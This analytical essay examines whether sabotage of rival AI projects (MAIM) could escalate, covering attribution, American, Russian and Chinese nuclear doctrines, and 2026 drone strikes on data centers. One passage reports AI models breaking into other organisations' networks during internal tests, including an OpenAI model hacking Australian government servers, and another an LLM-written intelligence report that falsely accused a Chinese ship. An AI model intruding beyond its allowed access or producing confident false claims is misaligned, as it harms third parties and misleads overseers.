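Secrecy can also prevent escalation, even when the victim knows who attacked. The political scientist Austin Carson developed this idea in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article about the Korean War, and later in his book *Secret Wars*. American and Soviet pilots fought each other over Korea. According to a Lawfare review of the book, rival great powers often knew about each other's secret operations and tacitly helped to hide them. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson says both sides wanted to avoid escalation.

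Shulsky (2019), in a review of *Secret Wars*, explains two ways in which secrecy limits escalation. Keeping an operation quiet avoids stirring up hawkish opinion in either country, so leaders remain free to settle for less than victory. It also signals to the other side that the leaders behind the operation want the conflict to stay limited.

After an attack on a data center, Washington might conclude that China was responsible but publicly blame an electrical fault. It could then confront Beijing in private, or sabotage a Chinese project in return. Good attribution would help here, because Washington would know whom to bargain with.

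The secret probably wouldn't last. Carson's cases are interventions in other countries' wars, where governments could control much of what the public heard. American data centers belong to companies with employees, customers and investors, who would notice if a major project stopped for months. Rid and Buchanan note that private security companies publish the most detailed reports on who is behind cyberattacks. The attacker's own officials may also talk. War on the Rocks' *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* notes that current and former American officials anonymously acknowledged responsibility for Stuxnet. China's government could probably keep such a secret longer than the American government.

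Carson's argument also works best when the main pressure to escalate comes from the public. If the president and his advisers believed that sabotage had deprived the country of a decisive lead, hiding the sabotage from voters would not remove their own reasons to retaliate.

### Whether MAIM can do without attribution

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a builder even if no one could identify the saboteur. They are right about deterrence by denial, because a builder that expects its project to fail can be deterred without knowing who would sabotage it.

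Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that deniable attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation. That is a problem for the state building the AI but an advantage for the saboteur, so it is compatible with the claim that MAIM can work without attribution. But Mueller adds that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, so that claim holds only for the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder.

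Other parts of MAIM do need attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if communication fails, early acts of sabotage can signal to a builder that it has crossed a line. But a builder that blames faulty chips will miss this signal, and one that blames the wrong rival may retaliate against the wrong country. A builder that is willing to stop also needs to know who can promise to end the sabotage. If China and Russia were both attacking, China could not promise that Russia would stop.

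Announcing an escalation ladder would also make a state an obvious suspect. Suppose China's announcement raised the officials' starting estimate that China was responsible in the worked example to 80%, with 15% for Russia and 5% for the rest. After finding the easily faked code, they would then put China's share at 87% instead of 72%, above the 75% threshold. Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason than China to attack, would find it easier to let China take the blame. Under MAIM, China would therefore need a believable way to tell Washington that it was not behind an attack.

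Carson's work suggests that a saboteur might send its message more safely by admitting its role privately to the target government and denying it in public. But if China did this, Washington would know whom to punish, and China would lose the protection that Mueller describes. A saboteur that identifies itself to bargain can't also fully rely on anonymity to avoid retaliation.

### New ways to get it wrong

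AI training runs break down so often that a victim may not be able to tell an attack from a fault. Fearon raises a similar problem with military equipment. If hackers are in everyone's systems, a government may not know whether the enemy or its own people caused a failure. He thinks this could make war slightly less likely if it affects both sides, because neither could be confident that a complicated attack would work. But a company racing to build superintelligence could, because of the same doubt, mistake an ordinary fault for the start of an attack.

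Iran mistakenly blamed the damage from Stuxnet on bad parts, poor engineering or saboteurs at home. A victim that expects sabotage is more likely to make the opposite mistake and see it where there is none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. AI companies that test their own defenses could cause similar false alarms.

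Hackers who use AI could make many of Rid and Buchanan's clues less useful. An AI agent can work through the night in any time zone and write comments in any language. If hackers in several countries use the same model, their code may look alike. AI could also let a criminal group do what once required a government, so an attack's difficulty would rule out fewer suspects than it did with Stuxnet. Investigators can use AI too, and the company that provides a model may have records of what the hackers asked it to do, though not if they ran an open model on their own computers.

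In 2026 AI systems broke into other organisations' networks without anyone telling them to. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got into other companies' networks during routine internal tests. In September, while Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert writes in *US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that this raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without any political decision.

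The teenagers who broke into Pentagon computers in 1998 weren't acting for a government, so hostile acts without a political decision are not new. But the teenagers had no connection to Iraq, so better evidence cleared Iraq. Better evidence might not clear the United States if an OpenAI model accidentally broke into a Chinese data center. Chinese investigators could correctly trace the intrusion to a leading American AI company, and Beijing might then conclude that Washington had ordered it. An American explanation that the model had escaped from a test would be true, but it would also be a convenient excuse for a real attack. Australia, as an American ally, had much less reason to suspect a real attack. The explanation would be more believable if the company had disclosed the accident before the Chinese found it.

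AI can also mislead the people who interpret the evidence. Biddle cites a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle's title overstates how close this came to war, because even a forcible boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis.

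Something similar could happen after a data center failed if a hurried analyst asked a model who was responsible and passed on a confident but wrong answer. Rid and Buchanan recommend that senior officials question the evidence themselves and, when the stakes are high enough, have a separate team repeat the whole analysis. That check would be much weaker if both teams relied on the same model, because both might repeat its mistake.

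## What nuclear doctrines and alliance guarantees cover

The United States, Russia and China have each said publicly when they might, or would not, respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. Strategists call these statements declaratory policy. Governments make them partly to deter attacks, so they are an imperfect guide to what a leader would do, but a potential saboteur has no better official guide. None of the three countries lists an attack on AI data centers as a reason for using nuclear weapons, so a saboteur would have to judge whether a data center fits terms that officials wrote with other targets in mind.

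### American policy since 2018

American administrations usually set out this policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The 2010 review, under President Obama, limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances". Under President Trump, the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* kept that phrase but added that such circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The nonprofit NTI calls the change unprecedented. These attacks include, but are not limited to, attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

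The Biden administration narrowed this. Under the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter nuclear attack, and there is a "very high bar" for using them. They also help to deter a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effect. The review doesn't name those attacks, but they presumably include cyberattacks, biological weapons and the destruction of satellites, according to Roll Call's *DOD strategy reports show rising nuclear tensions* (2022). Officials considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or to keep them only for deterring and answering nuclear attacks. They rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage".

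The second Trump administration decided not to write a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that declaratory policy in Trump's first term had been "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). Taken literally, that leaves the 2022 wording in force. But Colby has praised the earlier wording, which, unlike the 2022 wording, mentions infrastructure, so a Chinese planner can't be sure which applies to a data center.

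The administration wants to change the weapons available to a president. The Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy and will probably recommend more tactical weapons, which have a shorter range and a smaller yield. Colby argues that a president might refuse to order an all-out strike because the catastrophe would be out of proportion to the dispute, a long-standing problem for making nuclear threats believable. Wilkins (2026) reports in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the defense secretary in November to drop the plans, warning that leaders may see smaller weapons as more "usable".

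In principle, a smaller weapon makes a nuclear response to a smaller attack more credible. But Colby was talking about regional wars, and even the smallest nuclear weapon would be far out of proportion to a ruined training run. Correll described a range of American options, from "non-kinetic" ones through conventional force to nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Sabotage of a data center would presumably draw a response from the lower end of that range.

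Colby also said that neither the United States nor China will be able to "absolutely dominate", because both have nuclear weapons. This bears on the motive for sabotage, although he was discussing nuclear forces and not superintelligence. His remark fits Fearon's view better than the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Russia's five conditions

Russia's policy is more specific. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which the president approved that November, lists five conditions that would make nuclear use possible:

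- Russia has reliable data that someone has launched ballistic missiles at its territory or its allies' territory.
- An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad.
- An enemy's actions affect critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response.
- An attack with conventional weapons critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
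- Russia has reliable data that an enemy has launched aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons in large numbers and that they are crossing its border.

The fourth condition replaced a stricter one from the 2020 version, which required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

An attack on a Russian data center would meet the infrastructure condition only if Russia's nuclear forces depended on the data center. If they did, a cyberattack could be enough, because the condition doesn't specify a type of weapon. For other data centers, the means of attack matters more than the target. A single conventionally armed ballistic missile fired at one would meet the first condition, but a single cruise missile would not.

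If Russia sabotaged an American AI project and the United States retaliated with ballistic missiles, Russia's doctrine would allow it to respond with nuclear weapons. The doctrine also treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, so Moscow could hold the rest of NATO responsible for an American strike.

### China's promise not to go first

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The latest official statement, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), repeats this. On its face, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack or conventional strike on a Chinese data center.

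Outsiders doubt China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon thinks China might consider doing so if an attack threatened its command and control systems, or if the threat approached that of a nuclear strike. It also thinks Beijing might do so if defeat in a war over Taiwan endangered Communist rule, according to The Nation Thailand's *China’s expanding nuclear arsenal*. Some Chinese officials have privately insisted that a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would count as a nuclear attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*. China's forces are also growing. American intelligence believes that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026).

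A larger arsenal doesn't contradict a promise about when to use it, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to stress the Chinese threat. These doubts are also about nuclear forces, enormous damage and the survival of the regime. Sabotaging an ordinary data center would not fall into any of these categories, but sabotaging a project that the leadership considered essential to its survival might, if the Pentagon is right about Taiwan.

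China is less clear about cyberattacks. Its State Council Information Office condemns "a certain country", plainly the United States, for targeting other nations' critical infrastructure, but takes a "prudent approach" to applying the law of armed conflict in cyberspace. Even a saboteur that trusts Beijing not to respond with nuclear weapons therefore has little official guidance on when Beijing would treat a cyberattack as an act of war.

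### Whether a data center fits the terms

The table gives an interpretation of whether each policy leaves room for a nuclear response to three kinds of attack. Leaving room for a response is much weaker than promising one.

| Policy | Cyberattack that ruins a training run | Missile strike that destroys a data center | Attack on a site that nuclear forces depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Possibly, as an attack on infrastructure | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes |
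| United States, 2022 | Only if the effect counts as strategic | Only if the effect counts as strategic | Probably |
| Russia, 2024 | No | Yes for a ballistic missile, otherwise probably not | Yes, if it would disrupt a nuclear response |
| China, 2025 | No | No | Officially no, though some officials have disagreed |

The American answers depend on the meaning of "strategic", which the official wording doesn't settle. It could refer to the immediate damage, in which case an attack would have to hurt the country almost as badly as a nuclear weapon would. The Department of Defense seems to have had this meaning in mind in 2022, since it worried about non-nuclear attacks with "devastating effects". A cyberattack that killed nobody and wrecked only a half-trained model would fall far short. But "strategic" could also refer to the balance of power, in which case the same cyberattack might qualify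 if it deprived the United States of a decisive lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja overstate American policy when they write that American generals have indicated they would use nuclear force in response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They don't name or quote any general, so the claim is hard to check. The nearest official support is the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*. But the review only allowed the United States to "consider" nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, and the president, not the generals, would make the decision.

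The power grid's safety is weak evidence that nuclear ambiguity deters attacks, though Hendrycks and Khoja attribute it partly to that ambiguity. A rival has little reason to black out American cities in peacetime, and fear of a conventional war could explain its restraint equally well. Volt Typhoon's years of access to American energy networks also suggest that the ambiguity has not stopped rivals from preparing an attack.

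### When a commercial site also does military work

Entanglement could bring a data center under the clearest parts of these policies. A cloud company can train a commercial model, store hospital records and run military logistics in the same complex, and an attacker may treat the whole complex as a military target. For example, Iran's state media claimed in March 2026 that a data center in Bahrain hit by Iranian drones supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

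The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. A rival might want only to stop a training run, but the victim might think the attack is meant to disable its military computing before a war. In 2018, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton warned of a similar danger with satellites and other systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that lost them in a conventional war might think its enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

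An example with invented numbers shows how much the site's functions could matter. Suppose American officials think there is a 1% chance that China is about to start a war. They think the chance of China attacking a particular shared site is 50% if it is about to start a war, and 2% if it isn't but wants to slow down American AI. After an attack, they should put the chance of war at about 20%. If the site only trained AI, a China preparing for war would have less reason to attack it. If this lowered the 50% chance to 5%, the chance of war after an attack would be only about 2.5%.

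In a crisis over Taiwan, the officials might start from a 20% chance of war. An attack on the shared site would raise their estimate to 86%, and one on the site that only trained AI would raise it to 38%. Sabotage during a crisis would therefore alarm them even at a purely commercial site, and at a shared site they would probably take it as the start of a war.

If nuclear forces also relied on the site, the explicit terms of Russian policy and the 2018 American review would cover the attack. The attacker might not know this, because companies don't publish which computers their military customers use, and they can move work between sites. In its 2022 review, the Department of Defense acknowledged the risk that the United States could "unknowingly cross" an ambiguous nuclear threshold, and recommended better intelligence analysis, wargames and exercises in which officials play the enemy. China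 would need to study American cloud contracts at least as carefully before sabotaging an American site.

A government could reduce the risk of escalation by keeping military computing out of the sites that train its most advanced AI. Attackers would then be less afraid that sabotaging those sites would start a war, so a state that relied on that fear to protect its data centers might prefer to leave the functions mixed.

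### Data centers in allied countries

Some American companies build their data centers abroad, where the protection that the United States offers depends on the host country.

The American nuclear umbrella covers treaty allies such as Britain, Norway and Japan. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense describes NATO as a nuclear alliance and sets out plans to consult more closely on nuclear matters with Japan, South Korea and Australia. For sites in Japan and South Korea, the review also gives American nuclear weapons a role in deterring "rapid strategic attacks" by North Korea, even non-nuclear ones. Like the other American terms, this one leaves unclear whether the loss of a data center would count.

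Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. A missile strike on a data center in Norway would clearly qualify. NATO's leaders announced in 2014 that the alliance would decide case by case whether Article 5 applied to a cyberattack. In 2021 they added that a series of significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could, in some circumstances, trigger their own defense treaty.

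The 2021 addition applies to salami tactics. A saboteur that delayed a Norwegian project by a week at a time might keep each attack below the threshold of war, but NATO could still count the attacks together. It hasn't announced how many attacks, or how much damage, would cross the threshold.

Even if Article 5 of the NATO treaty applied, each member would choose its own response, which need not involve force. Members also decide by consensus whether to invoke the article, so the United States would have to convince more than thirty governments that it had identified the attacker. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

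The host country might also be less eager to retaliate than the United States. If sabotage in Norway ruined an American company's most important training run, Washington might believe it had lost a decisive lead, while Norway would have lost some expensive equipment. Norway would also be much closer to any fighting with Russia. Its government might prefer to call the sabotage an accident, which would make it harder for the United States to seek a NATO response.

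### Data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states have no mutual defense treaty with the United States. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither country belongs to NATO, and Article 5 of the NATO treaty doesn't cover American property in the Gulf. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has sections on deterrence in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, but none on the Gulf.

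American declaratory policy doesn't completely exclude countries without a defense treaty, such as the United Arab Emirates, because it refers to the vital interests of "allies and partners". A president could decide that an attack on a site in Abu Dhabi threatened a vital interest, especially if the site held much of America's most advanced computing. But no treaty obliges a president to decide that, and an attacker would have good reason to doubt that one would.

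US policy on attacks by Iran is fairly clear. The United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran is outside this promise because it hasn't complied. Even so, the United States relies on superior non-nuclear forces to deter Iranian aggression in the region as long as Iran has no nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Nuclear deterrence was therefore never meant to protect Gulf data centers from Iranian drones, so the attack in Bahrain is not evidence that it failed.

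Brookings warns that the United States may take on additional commitments to defend AI training sites abroad if those sites become concentrated and slow to replace. It offers the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips as an imperfect analogy. Such a commitment might discourage attacks, but it could also draw the United States into a regional war over a data center that a company built there for cheap power and foreign investment.

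China has never provided a nuclear umbrella for another country, according to its State Council Information Office. A Chinese company that trained AI abroad would have to rely on the host's defenses and on whatever non-nuclear help Beijing chose to give.

### What clearer policies would change

Vague nuclear policies probably deter missile strikes more than cyberattacks. Suppose, under the earlier decision rule, that a major war is twice as bad as domination. A covert cyberattack that cuts the chance of domination by 10 percentage points is then worthwhile if the risk of war is below 5%, and a missile strike that cuts it by 30 points is worthwhile if the risk is below 15%. If vague policies raise the risk from 1% to 2% for the cyberattack and from 8% to 18% for the strike, they would deter only the strike.

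The United States could clarify its doctrine most by saying whether "strategic" refers to the damage an attack does or to its effect on the balance of power, but it has reasons not to. If it chose damage, a rival would know that a cyberattack on a training run that killed no one carried little risk of a nuclear response. Choosing the balance of power would mean threatening nuclear war over ruined computer files, and few people would believe the threat. The Pentagon doesn't plan to publish its current review. By law, Congress has to receive a summary of any changes to the president's guidance on using nuclear weapons, but Beijing would learn little from it unless someone made it public.

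Statements about entanglement would be easier to make. The United States could announce that its leading AI training sites have no role in commanding nuclear forces, and China could do the same. China could also confirm that its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would still hold after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or their command systems. Neither government could easily check the other's claim about its data centers, but each would have good reason to tell the truth, because a false claim could lead a rival to disable part of its nuclear command by mistake.

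## What followed physical attacks on data centers and on nuclear powers

In two separate wars in 2026, Iran and Ukraine deliberately struck large commercial data centers. Iran hit American-owned sites in the Gulf, and Ukraine hit sites inside Russia, whose nuclear doctrine lists a mass drone attack as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons. How the victims responded is better evidence of escalation risk than their declared policies, and so is the older record of crises over nuclear programs.

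### Iran's attacks on Amazon

In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. In September AWS said it could not recover the data that customers had kept only at two of the sites. Most customers had used backups to resume work elsewhere.

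These attacks are weak evidence about retaliation. The United States was already fighting Iran, so nobody can separate a response to the data center strikes from the rest of the war. The sites were also company property in countries that have no mutual defense treaty with Washington.

The attacks had a clearer effect on where companies might build. Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, originally planned as a ten-square-mile AI campus. According to Martin, the project is reportedly under review, and insurance for such sites costs more. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. An attacker can therefore slow AI development by making a whole region look unsafe, even if it destroys few AI chips. This works in the Gulf because American companies can build elsewhere. They would have fewer alternatives if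 the threatened region were the United States.

### Russia and Ukraine

By the autumn of 2026, Russia had spent years attacking Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine was hitting Russian oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. Data centers then became targets too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, that Russia had intensified its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications since mid-September. ISW thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield.

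On September 25 Russia damaged a Datagroup data center in Kyiv, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day Russia hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. The strikes cut internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". It then posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

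Ukraine began its reply on October 8 with a drone strike on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs the country's main search engine and much of its cloud computing. Over the next ten days Ukraine hit four more data centers. The table draws on *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026) and *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026).

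| Date in October 2026 | Owner and place | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown of a site with two of the company's three supercomputers |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Strike on the AI hub of Russia's biggest bank, which gave few details |
| 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Strike on a site serving Russia's main social network, which gave few details |

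On the first day, Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70% of its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Banking, ride-hailing and navigation services failed across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings.

Yandex had rehearsed for an accident that disabled one of its data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Accidents at separate sites rarely coincide. If each of six sites had an independent 2% chance of failing in a given month, three or more would fail in the same month about once in 6,500 months. An attacker can easily make several sites fail together, so spare capacity that protects an AI company against breakdowns may protect it poorly against sabotage.

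Ukraine had prepared better in one respect, since it kept critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. Russia's territory is also too large for its air defenses to cover, according to Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group.

### How much damage the October strikes did

In early assessments, most of the experts that ABC News cited on October 22 expected repairs to take months or even years, and the internet activist Mikhail Klimarev said the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race.

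The October targets had held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, but most services were working again three weeks later, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the other 3%.

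Recovering customers' data is easier than replacing the computers that train AI. Yandex's supercomputers use A100 chips, designed by the American company Nvidia, and Russia can't easily buy more. Martin therefore expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further. But he expects almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already far behind. He cites a university with Kremlin ties, which estimates that Russia trails the two leading countries by up to three to five years.

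Physical attacks can thus cause months of delay, which would be hard to achieve with covert cyber sabotage. But Ukraine gave up any chance of hiding its role. President Volodymyr Zelensky discussed the first strike with journalists the same day.

### Who started it

Zelensky presented the strike as retaliation, saying "We hit back," according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026). Since late September, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine.

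President Vladimir Putin gave the opposite account on October 15. "They started it. They shouldn't have started it," he told a business audience, after mentioning energy facilities and data centers. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he might have meant Ukrainian strikes on Russian data centers or Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. He seemed to be describing a longer exchange, in which Ukraine attacked Russian warehouses and Russia retaliated against other targets.

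On data centers alone, the dates support Ukraine, because Russia's Defense Ministry publicly defended its own strikes twelve days before Ukraine hit Sasovo. But either government can choose an earlier starting point that makes the other the aggressor, such as the invasion for Ukraine or the warehouses for Putin.

The dispute over whether sabotage under MAIM is coercion or self-defense would be even harder to settle, because two governments might disagree about whether a bid for dominance was under way, while Russia and Ukraine could see what each had hit.

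### Russia's response through November

Russia kept attacking the same type of target. On October 10, between the second and third strikes on Yandex, Russia hit a data center in Odesa and a bank facility in Kyiv. Five days later, Putin said Russia was already responding and that Ukraine should have thought about the consequences, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). He did not threaten a new kind of retaliation.

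At home, the government tried to keep essential services running. Putin held a meeting on digital security on October 14 but did not mention the strikes in the public part. On November 2 he signed a decree requiring private data center owners to reserve 10% of their capacity to support the country's IT infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026). Later that month he ordered a program to build data centers in coal-mining regions, starting with Yakutia and the Kuzbass in Siberia, the Russian technology site CNews reported. Those regions are far from Ukraine, but they also have plenty of coal for power, so the program may not be a response to the strikes.

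Both governments answered attacks on data centers with more attacks on data centers, which gives some support to the idea that retaliation stays proportionate. The exchange gives little support to the idea that retaliation deters, since Ukraine's first strikes, which followed Russia's September strikes, did not stop Russia from attacking again. Over the longer war, the targets expanded in small steps from power plants to include refineries, warehouses and finally data centers, which is the pattern that critics of limited sabotage fear.

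### Whether Russia made a nuclear threat

No known Russian nuclear threat singled out the data center strikes, although Russian officials talked about nuclear weapons both before and after them.

Some of that talk began before either side's data center campaign, so it could not have been a response to those attacks. In August, a growing number of Russian officials thought the war could eventually lead to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, according to Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the next day that Russia was giving a "heavy response" to Ukrainian strikes on its economy but "simply doesn't need" to escalate, according to Meduza's *Kremlin says Russia doesn’t need military escalation* (2026). On October 1, a week before the Sasovo strike, he said Russia was not thinking of using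 its nuclear weapons, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

The most explicit warning came on November 23 from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. He wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). But he added that Russia weighs all the circumstances and responds in proportion to the damage. He often makes such threats and has limited power of his own. A week earlier, Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration that nuclear war can't be won and should never be fought.

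ISW read Medvedev's article as an attempt to make Western governments stop Ukraine's drone and missile strikes on Russia, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. That would include strikes on data centers, but also on refineries, air bases and many other targets. In early December Peskov dismissed a Financial Times report, which cited a former Kremlin official, that Russia might use nuclear weapons because of a possible war with Europe. He told journalists to listen to officials only while they are in office, RIA Novosti reported.

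Russia showed restraint even though its doctrine arguably allowed a nuclear response. One of the doctrine's five conditions covers drones crossing the border in large numbers, which had become routine. A government that judged the risk of nuclear use from the written conditions alone would therefore have overestimated it. Relying on the text could also lead a government to underestimate the risk, since a leader who ignores the conditions when the stakes are low could also use nuclear weapons in a more serious crisis without any of them being met.

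### Other attacks on nuclear powers

Before the Yandex strikes, other attacks had targeted things that nuclear powers valued. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's reactor at Dimona. Most experts believe Israel already had nuclear weapons, but it did not retaliate, partly because the United States urged it not to.

In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. The bombers can carry nuclear weapons and are part of Russia's deterrent. Russia responded with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. The attack on the bombers is closer to the useful kind of case described earlier, in which modest damage affects something essential to the victim's survival. But Russia keeps most of its long-range nuclear weapons on land-based missiles and submarines, so it could lose some bombers and still retaliate against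 anyone, while a state that lost a race to superintelligence might have no other means of protecting itself.

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. India blamed Pakistan for a massacre of tourists in Kashmir and fired missiles at alleged militant camps across the border. On the last day it hit air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The two sides then agreed to a ceasefire. The fighting shows that a nuclear power can strike another's territory without causing a nuclear war, but also that such an exchange can reach sensitive targets within days.

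### American plans against China's bomb, 1963–64

A rival's nuclear program in the 1960s is probably the closest parallel to a superintelligence project, because it promised a new kind of power that its neighbors could still hope to prevent. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) studied one such case in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, using declassified American records.

The prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed President Kennedy. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also considered air strikes, covert sabotage and the use of commandos from Taiwan.

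Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, since American nuclear forces would remain far stronger. Strikes might miss facilities the United States did not know about, and China could rebuild the rest within several years. An unprovoked attack would also cause serious political damage.

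In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites. But they agreed to look closely at attacking the sites if the United States ended up fighting China for another reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

In late August, American intelligence wrongly judged that China's test would probably come after the end of the year. It also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium plant might have missed the plant that supplied the uranium. Arnold fears similar mistakes about AI projects.

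China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in 1964, so the American decision not to attack shows that a state may hold back for reasons other than nuclear deterrence. The advisers doubted that an attack would do much good (a small q in the earlier decision rule) or that a Chinese bomb would be a disaster (a small L). Mazarr makes similar arguments about AI today, but they would persuade fewer officials if superintelligence seemed likely to make existing nuclear arsenals useless.

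It also matters whether a conflict is already under way, because adding a program to a war's targets is a much smaller decision than starting a war to destroy it. This supports Delaney's point that sabotage would seem less outlandish during a fight over Taiwan.

### The Soviet–Chinese crisis of 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union threatened China, which by then had nuclear weapons. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. More fighting followed, and Moscow pressed China to negotiate, but China refused for months.

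In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The director of the CIA then told journalists that Moscow had been asking its allies similar questions. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leaders seriously considered an attack or only wanted China to hear that they might.

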